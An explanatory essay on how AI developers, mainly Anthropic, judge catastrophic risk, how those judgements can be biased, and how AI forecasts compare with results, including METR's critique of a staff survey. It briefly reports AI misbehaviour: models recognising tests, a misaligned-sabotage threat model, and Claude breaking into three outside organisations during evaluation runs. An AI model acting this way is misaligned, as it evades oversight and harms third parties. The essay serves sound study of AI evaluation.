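# How institutions respond when their own judgements of AI risk prove biased

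## What a biased risk judgement is

Companies that build advanced AI models also judge how dangerous those models are. Before a release, and at intervals afterwards, their staff test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or act against its operators' instructions. Executives then decide whether to accept the remaining danger. A risk judgement is a conclusion about how likely a system is to cause a given harm, whether or not it is expressed as a number. Such judgements are biased when the errors across many of them tend to be in the same direction, whether or not anyone intends it.

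The organisation that makes the judgement also gains from releasing the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* observed that the value of such a business depends on the spread of a technology that its own developers say could cause worldwide harm. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that the company could not guarantee it would correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

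A conflict of interest is a reason to check a judgement, but it doesn't prove the judgement wrong. Developers do sometimes act against their short-term interest. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a substantial delay when only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

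### How a developer reaches a verdict

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, sets out the steps in some detail. Staff begin with threat models, the specific ways in which a model might do great harm. The policy names four:

- help for people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon;
- help for well-funded teams trying to make new kinds;
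- sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend;
- automation of research in sensitive fields, above all AI research itself.

Staff then test the model and compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause.

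No test measures either condition directly, so staff have to judge. Anthropic (2026) surveyed its own staff as part of deciding, in February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. It conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Next, internal experts draft a risk report, which is the developer's published argument about the risk its models pose. Colleagues then look for gaps in the draft. For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement of the conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

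The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. The board and a separate oversight trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve it themselves only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic publishes a version every three to six months, with some passages removed.

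At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* has a group of internal leaders recommend safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, models that reach the "High" threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and models that reach the "Critical" threshold also need them during development.

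These procedures bring close together two stages that risk managers in other fields separate: analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, and evaluation, which determines whether the risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the usual stages as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A company that correctly finds a high risk and takes it anyway may be reckless, but its estimate isn't biased. The estimate is biased when the wish to release the model alters it. At Anthropic, the same two people make the final decisions on whether the assessment is adequate and on what the company does next, so this bias is hard to rule out.

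Regulators mostly get involved after all this. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its existing practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Those rules draw on the developers' own frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring outside testing and giving regulators the power to block a release or even internal use, but these measures have not been adopted.

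### Bias, noise and honest uncertainty

Suppose five reviewers each estimate how often an attacker will get past a model's safeguards. They answer 10, 12, 8, 11 and 9 per cent. The true rate is 20 per cent.

The average estimate is 10, so the bias is −10 percentage points. The reviewers also differ slightly among themselves, and this scatter among judgements that should agree is noise. Its usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the group's own mean. Here that is (0 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2. The two parts add up to the total error:

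mean squared error = bias² + variance

In the example, 100 + 2 = 102. Averaging the five answers removes the 2 but leaves the 100, and adding a thousand more reviewers of the same kind would not reduce it.

A second panel answers 5, 35, 10, 30 and 20 per cent. Its average is exactly right, but its variance is 130, so its typical member does worse than a typical member of the first panel. Anyone who saw only the two sets of answers would probably trust the first panel, because its members agree.

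Bias is harder to measure than noise, which is a practical difficulty for anyone checking a developer. A company can measure noise without knowing the true risk, by giving the same evidence to several teams who don't confer and comparing their answers. It can't measure bias this way, because teams that all make the same error will still agree.

Honest uncertainty is neither of these. If attackers succeed 20 per cent of the time, a reviewer who says 20 per cent has made no mistake, even though nobody can predict which attempts will succeed. If her forecasts are scored against the outcomes, with a success counted as 100 and a failure as 0, her mean squared error is still 1,600. The biased panel's would be 1,702. Even an error of ten points adds only about 6 per cent to the score, a difference that would be easy to miss in a short record.

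A published rating can also mix an estimate with the uncertainty around it. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic later repeated the rating for its model Claude Fable 5.1 and attributed the change to increased uncertainty. Yet according to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Readers can't tell from the word "low" alone whether it is a best estimate or a best estimate with a safety margin added, and only the former can fairly be called biased.

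### Where the lean comes from

Some causes of bias are cognitive, meaning that they come from how people handle information and would operate even if nobody cared what the answer was. Anchoring is staying too close to a starting estimate. For example, a reviewer who begins from last year's rating of "very low" may adjust too little for a much stronger model. Confirmation bias is the habit of finding what one expects, as when a tester who thinks a model knows little virology reads an ambiguous answer as a failure. Overconfidence is being more certain than one's accuracy justifies, as when an engineer gives ranges that should contain the truth nine times in ten but do so only five times.

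Other causes are motivational. An employee whose shares will rise after a launch has money at stake. A team that finds a worrying result two days before a release date may have time to repeat the test but not to investigate the result. Loyalty is a less obvious cause, as when a tester would rather not embarrass the friend who built the safeguard.

These pressures more often lead to motivated reasoning than to lying. People weigh evidence more leniently when it supports the conclusion they want, and usually feel that they are being careful. The two kinds of cause also combine, because someone who wants a favourable conclusion has a reason to stay close to a favourable first estimate.

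Bias can also exaggerate danger, and exaggeration delays useful systems and leads people to ignore warnings. A safety team may win staff and budget when the threat looks large, and a reviewer may expect blame for a missed disaster but none for a false alarm. A document's purpose can also affect how it presents risk. Nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's share prospectus are about risks, and an expert on share offerings told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of them. A company has legal reasons to leave nothing out of a prospectus, while in a risk report it is also defending its decision to carry on, so neither document is a neutral assessment of the danger.

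### Why nobody can score rare catastrophes directly

The usual check on a forecaster is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10 per cent likely should happen. The check needs many forecasts and a fair number of events.

Outcomes are often little help in judging whether an estimate of catastrophic risk is biased. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 20. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99 per cent on the first estimate and about 60 per cent on the second. Ten such years would therefore favour the first estimate only weakly, even though the two differ fiftyfold.

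Verbal ratings make the problem worse because the same words can fit different probabilities. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list eight claims that lead to the overall rating for misalignment. One is that a hidden, severe and pervasive form of it is "very unlikely"; another is that catastrophic harm from such a form is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". As an illustration, if "very unlikely" means 1 per cent and mitigation works 60 per cent of the time, the remaining chance is 0.4 per cent. If "very unlikely" means 5 per cent, the remaining chance is 2 per cent.

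Testers can replace the missing catastrophe with many smaller trials. If none of them fails, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record, which is close to 3/n for large n. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

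Even a large number of trials without a failure may not rule out frequent failures when a model is widely used. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs in July 2026 and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. If the review had found no break-ins, the upper bound on the break-in rate would still have been about 1 in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a model performing a million such tasks a day would cause about 21 break-ins daily.

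The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The resemblance is doubtful for models that may recognise a test, a problem Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment.

### Indirect signs of bias

Outcomes can't show whether a risk judgement is biased, so a reviewer has to look at how an organisation reaches its conclusions. One sign of bias is a run of errors in the same direction. If errors were equally likely to fall either way, five independent errors would all fall in the same direction about one time in sixteen, while two would do so half the time.

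rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, counts two of four threat models that moved up in severity. That is weak evidence, partly because models keep getting stronger and an accurate rating should rise with them. Corrections to past judgements are more telling. One of the two increases was of this kind: it followed Anthropic's disclosure of a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

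Some testing errors usually bias results in one direction. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Tests without these techniques can miss a dangerous skill but will hardly ever show one that the model lacks. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, which may well be right, but this was again the company's own judgement.

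Another sign of bias is checking unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. For example, a test might miss a dangerous ability 20 per cent of the time. A team accepts every reassuring result and repeats every alarming one up to twice, stopping if a repeat looks safe. If the repeats are independent, a dangerous model now passes 49 per cent of the time. Each repeat may have had a sensible reason, such as a software fault or an odd prompt, but the team's judgement is biased because it never looks for such faults when the model passes.

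Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information seldom reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Even when assessors receive private access, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work.

A reviewer can more easily spot a conclusion stronger than its evidence, because the published argument contains both. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too near the top for the tests to show how much further their abilities go. The company kept its rating at "low" but expressed less confidence in it. Lower confidence is the right response to weaker evidence, but whether it is enough depends on what else supports the rating. A reviewer should ask how much worse the tests would have to become before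 Anthropic changed the rating.

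## What happens when AI risk forecasts are checked against results

The people who forecast AI catastrophes also predict nearer events, such as when a model will pass a given test or how much it will help a beginner in a laboratory. Some of those predictions can now be checked. Most of these come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. There aren't many, and they don't all err in the same direction.

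### A virology test that models passed early

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert answered 0.3 per cent. Respondents answered again for 13 scenarios in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had gained some new ability. In several scenarios, the median expert's estimate rose to about 1.5 per cent.

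In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting, or finding out why an experiment failed. A question might show a photograph of an unhealthy cell culture and ask which step most likely caused the problem. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes 322 questions, many with images, that 57 virologists helped develop. Many came from problems in the virologists' own experiments, and a web search seldom turns up the answer.

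The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and covers practical knowledge that could help either a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Scores aren't always comparable. The report counts 279 questions in the full test but gives the Beam model's results for only the 107 that don't need images. More importantly, the test doesn't require any hands-on work.

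The survey's risk estimates are for 2028, but one of its other forecasts can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most respondents thought no model would match the best team until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. By then, models could probably also give strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

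Part of this error was probably that forecasters underestimated what AI could already do. AI Frontiers also reported how models compared with individual virologists, each of whom answered questions from their own speciality. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat 53 per cent of them, and o1, the predecessor of o3, scored at the 89th percentile. Matching the best team is harder than matching a typical virologist, but anyone who had known those scores would hardly have put the event more than five years away.

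The estimates also suggest that the experts gave a test score a lot of weight. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, slightly below the 1.5 per cent they attached to a high score on the virology test. These medians come from separate questions, and the gap is too small to mean much. But one would expect the first estimate to be much higher, because widespread ability to make a virus is surely far more alarming than a high mark on a multiple-choice test.

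### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, that directly measured how much practical help LLMs give novices. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Staff gave safety training and stated the goals but didn't supply protocols or say which materials to use.

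The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Five of the 76 people without AI finished all three core tasks (6.6 per cent), compared with four of the 77 with it (5.2 per cent).

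In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these results with predictions they had collected beforehand from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. Hong and colleagues had made the same kind of error when planning the trial, assuming rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent.

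Chance doesn't explain a miss this large. If the true rate were 27 per cent, we would expect about 21 of the 77 people with AI to have finished. The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but whether they overestimated the AI depends on the measure used.

The forecasters' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate from 12 to 27 per cent, which is a ratio of 2.25 and a difference of 15 percentage points. The observed ratio was 0.79, but there were only nine successes in total, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and a ratio of 2.25 is still possible. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with a rough interval of −9 to +6, which excludes 15. The percentage-point difference matters more for public safety because it determines how many extra people could do the work.

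The virologists' forecasts implied a ratio of only 1.33, the smallest of any group for which Parry and colleagues give figures. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence across tasks and estimated almost the same ratio for the core sequence, 1.32, though with a wide range of 0.69 to 2.35. With only 17 virologists, the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that their mistake was mostly about beginners and only slightly about AI.

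The models did seem to help somewhat. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues monitored. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers warned against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models and more practised users might do better. The trial also doesn't show that a novice could manage the whole process alone, since staff provided the laboratory and materials.

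Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This revision was modest and probably reasonable, since novices with chatbots are only one source of the risk.

The forecasters' predictions for a repeat of the trial moved closer together. The median forecast was 7 per cent success with AI in 2026, and the middle half ranged from 6 to 7.5 per cent. In a group of 77, five successes is the only result in that range. The forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's answers, and may simply have anchored on them. Their closer agreement shows only that their forecasts have become less noisy.

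### Why a single correction would fail

The model o3 matched the best team of virologists on a written test more than five years before most respondents expected any model to do so. Yet access to a set of tools that included o3 did not make novices more likely to finish the core tasks in the laboratory.

An official who concludes from the virology test that experts underestimate AI might double their next forecast. That would raise the forecast for novices with AI from 27 to 54 per cent, about ten times the observed rate. An official who saw the laboratory result first might instead discount every claim about AI, and would then have predicted the virology result for even later than 2030.

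Both errors may come from the belief that test scores closely follow practical usefulness. Someone who thinks a model needs real laboratory skill to do well on the test will expect success to come late. The same person, after learning that models have succeeded, will expect beginners to benefit a great deal. The published medians fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't show whether the same people made both errors.

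Hong and colleagues suggest why a model can score well on a test without being very useful to novices. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. AI Frontiers had called the virology test a reasonable proxy for useful ability and concluded that public models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude". The trial is evidence against that inference for novices, but it does not show how much the models help trained biologists, who may be better able to use the abilities the test measures.

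The distinction matters because developers rely heavily on such tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that automatically graded question sets make up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's published biological-risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

The two surveys' estimates of the risk are also hard to reconcile. Experts in the first said the yearly risk would rise to 1.5 per cent if a model matched the best virologists. Models had matched them by the time of the second survey, but its median forecaster still put the risk at 0.3 per cent, for a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The two samples weren't the same, and some respondents may not have heard about the test result. Still, a conditional forecast isn't much use for planning if experts don't raise their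 estimates when the condition is met.

### Programmers who felt faster

People can also misjudge AI after using it for weeks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for nearly every task. They predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent, but tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

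Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate. The researchers offered to pay 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, some of them from leading AI companies, for accurate predictions. The economics experts predicted savings of 39 per cent, and the machine learning experts predicted 38 per cent.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't poor judges of their work in general. They were wrong specifically about what AI contributed. Becker and colleagues cautioned that the projects were large and mature, and that AI might well help people working on unfamiliar code.

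The 19 per cent slowdown is out of date, since it was measured with tools from the first half of 2025. In February METR (2026) reported a second experiment. Among ten programmers who had returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Among 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less. METR considered both figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back tasks for that reason.

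In May METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and it judged both claims overstated.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the view that their answers were more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial. It also says they may have overcorrected, or their work may be different. METR can't tell which explanation is right without a new measurement of how much AI speeds up its staff.

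### Expert panels on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters to predict near-term events and risks up to 2100. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI's performance on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. They underestimated it by more on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

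The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so they didn't underestimate every new technology.

After publishing these findings in September 2025, the institute surveyed a newer panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers between 20 November and 20 December about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that its median expert is "substantially underestimating"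 progress.

This is a real miss, but it rests on little evidence. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in the relevant set. A forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two. The earlier leading models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

### Which errors show bias

| Source | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result | What the error shows |
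|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 46 experts, 22 generalists | When will a model match the best virology team? | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Surprise alone; bias when set beside other test forecasts |
| Parry and colleagues | 77 experts and superforecasters | How many novices will finish with AI? | 27% | 5.2% | Surprise |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 programmers | How does AI change task time? | 24% less | 19% more | Bias in this setting |
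| Forecasting Research Institute | 169 experts and superforecasters | Will AI reach four levels of performance? | 24.6% (experts), 9.7% (superforecasters), on average | All four reached | Probable bias, stronger for superforecasters |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts | Best score on hard programming problems in 2026? | 14% | At least 33% | Further evidence of the same bias |

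The programmers are the clearest case of bias. They erred in the same direction before and after the work, and doing tasks both with and without AI barely changed their estimates. The laboratory forecasts were further off, but they concern a single trial with one set of models. Until someone repeats the trial, we can't tell whether forecasters habitually overestimate how much AI helps with practical work in biology or were wrong only this once.

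Forecasts of AI test scores fall between these cases. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 per cent. The results weren't independent, because general progress in language models contributed to all of them. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000, and the forecasts would look very poor. If the results tended to happen together, the chance could be as high as 2.3 per cent, or 1 in 43, which is the probability of the least likely one. The same calculation for the experts gives a range from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 12, which is much weaker evidence of poor forecasting.

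Adding forecasters doesn't solve this problem. When *n* errors all have the same spread and each pair has a correlation of *r*, they carry only as much information as this number of independent errors:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.5, four questions provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and 169 forecasters as much as about two independent ones. The case for bias therefore depends mainly on the same error recurring over time. Panels underestimated AI test scores in 2022, in the virology survey, and in late 2025, after the institute had published the earlier errors.

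A decision-maker also can't simply trust whichever group did best last time. Superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did in both the laboratory trial and the AI tests, which made them more accurate on the trial but less accurate on the tests. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks up to 2100.

None of these surveys tested people while they were deciding whether to release a model. A developer's staff can test models before the public sees them, so they might have avoided part of the virology error. But unlike superforecasters answering a survey, they usually have shares, deadlines and colleagues to think about. People evidently misjudge AI even when they have nothing to gain from the answer, but we can't tell from these results how much a financial stake adds to the error. Officials can be surprised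 too, and the UK AI Security Institute has had to revise its own trends for AI cyber skills. Developers and regulators could learn more about their own assessors by scoring them on questions with known answers.

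## A staff survey used to rule out a dangerous capability

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. This mattered because a model that can do AI research may speed up the creation of more powerful ones. Anthropic considers automated research, in AI and in fields such as robotics and cyberwarfare, the threat most likely to transform the world. It rated this risk from Opus 4.6 "very low", based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

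### Why Anthropic asked its staff

A developer can normally rule out an ability by showing that a model fails tests that anyone with the ability would pass. Opus 4.6 no longer failed enough of these tests for this to work. It scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 that the set's designer had chosen to represent an entry-level researcher, and it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in another such set. It had more room to improve on the hard problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, where it solved about 21 of 45.

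The model scored so high that the tests could no longer rule out that it could do the job. The scores didn't prove that it could, since researchers also spend weeks on problems that nobody has clearly defined. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey and on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work.

Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it plan and carry out long tasks). Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage its own work on a vague, week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

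A "yes" would have brought further duties under Anthropic's rules, which gave the company a reason to prefer a "no". The practical stakes were limited, though, because the main extra duty was to explain in writing how the company had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to do that for Opus 4.6, so the survey mattered most for the risk rating.

### What sixteen answers could rule out

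METR, the non-profit that ran the programmer trial, examined this part of the risk report and saw Anthropic's unpublished survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects most seriously to the answer options, where the lowest probability was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

An employee who saw no chance that the threshold would be crossed had to give the same answer as one who put the chance at 49 per cent. Anthropic could have published the same result if all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, which would hardly support a rating of "very low". Anthropic did state the 50 per cent cut-off in its report, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem.

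Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random from its technical staff and all 16 had said no, up to 17 per cent of the whole staff could still have held the opposite view, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

Anthropic didn't pick the survey respondents at random. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. That made the group more typical of users, but typical users aren't necessarily the best judges of what a model could do with better tools. METR was especially doubtful that people could judge the limits of a model they had spent little time with. Respondents also relied partly on their experience with versions of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic hadn't finished training. Heavy users, on the other hand, may be enthusiasts who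 overrate the model.

In the same survey, staff gave widely varying estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, from 30 to 700 per cent. The median was 100 per cent, and lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes a mean of 152 per cent from the system card Anthropic published with the model. Some of this spread may be real, because people's jobs differ. But METR had already found that experienced programmers misjudged whether AI made them faster or slower, and it doubted that Anthropic's staff were well calibrated on a harder question.

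The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title named the safety level Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and its first line said the answers would be a main input to that decision. A heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR didn't object to telling staff the purpose, but it thought the heading could anchor them to a low estimate, which it rated a minor issue. That rating seems fair, because nobody has tested how the same staff would have answered a neutral version.

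Even better answers would have left a gap in the argument, because the survey asked only about replacing a researcher completely. METR pointed out that AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research. Progress might then accelerate enormously even though no model had replaced a researcher. Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for every other field. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument that automation wouldn't first reach another field, such as weapons research.

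### Five answers that changed

Five of the 16 respondents didn't choose the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic followed up by direct message only with these five, whose answers implied more risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection.

In an invented example, a company has 100 staff, of whom 30 think that a model is near a threshold and 70 don't. In each group, 20 per cent misreport their view by mistake. As a result, 14 of the unworried people report that the model is near the threshold, and six of the worried people report that it isn't.

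| Method | Calculation | People counted as worried |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 24 + 14 | 38 |
| Correct only the alarming answers | 38 − 14 | 24 |
| Correct everyone's answers | 38 − 14 + 6 | 30 |

Following up only the alarms makes the count more accurate, moving it from eight too high to six too low, but the remaining error is always an undercount. If the true share of worried people is *q* and a share *e* of them misreport, the company will count *q*(1 − *e*), which is too low whenever *e* is above zero. A survey meant to rule out a danger should be most careful to avoid undercounting.

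The undercount appears even if every follow-up conversation is neutral, and pressure on respondents would make it worse. If a quarter of the 24 people who were sincerely alarmed changed their answers when questioned, the count would fall to 18.

METR's main concern was that the follow-ups might have put pressure on employees, who may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that the pressure had been strong, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-ups. It rated the issue minor.

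How much the one-sided follow-up distorted Anthropic's result depends on why the five answered as they did. If they had imagined an easier threshold than the real one, it made sense to prioritize checking their answers. That mistake tends to produce false alarms, and anyone who thought the model would fail the easier threshold would presumably also expect it to fail the real one. But if the five changed their minds because they were asked to reconsider, some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" might also have changed theirs if Anthropic had asked them.

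Anthropic also miscounted one of the five, who never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it makes the answer missing rather than negative. METR suggested that an accurate summary would say that one participant hadn't directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up.

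Fifteen reassuring answers are statistically almost as strong evidence as 16, so the correction matters more for what readers could learn about the process. The risk report said that "none of the participants" thought the model met the threshold, but it didn't mention that five had first answered otherwise, which readers could find only in the system card.

### METR's verdict

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through automated research in any field. But it found the evidence in the risk report "inadequate to establish this". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on that evidence.

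METR agreed because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible accounts of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR considered this material meaningful evidence of lower risk but still needed the outside evidence to be confident.

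METR said that the outside evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, so it could support the verdict in May but couldn't have helped Anthropic decide in February. Waiting for public use to settle the question worked because the model was too weak to automate research. With a stronger model, the same method would reveal the mistake only after the danger had begun.

When the model came out, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he thought Anthropic had chosen the right level of safeguards, but that its process for choosing them was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

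### The corrections

METR completed two versions of its review on 27 April. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed both to appear without redactions. METR advises readers to use the original version, which assesses the risk report as Anthropic first published it. The updated version accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make in response. METR (2026) had handled Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on the same model the same way.

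METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report by making clear that one respondent had never directly answered the key question and by inserting "modest" before the mention of better scaffolding. The survey question was about modest improvements, so omitting the word slightly overstated what the staff had said.

METR called the missing word a minor issue, though the omission could conceal a large difference. According to Anthropic, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one test. Some respondents thought that Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. The finding that no respondent expected the model to meet the threshold therefore depended on how much help the question allowed it.

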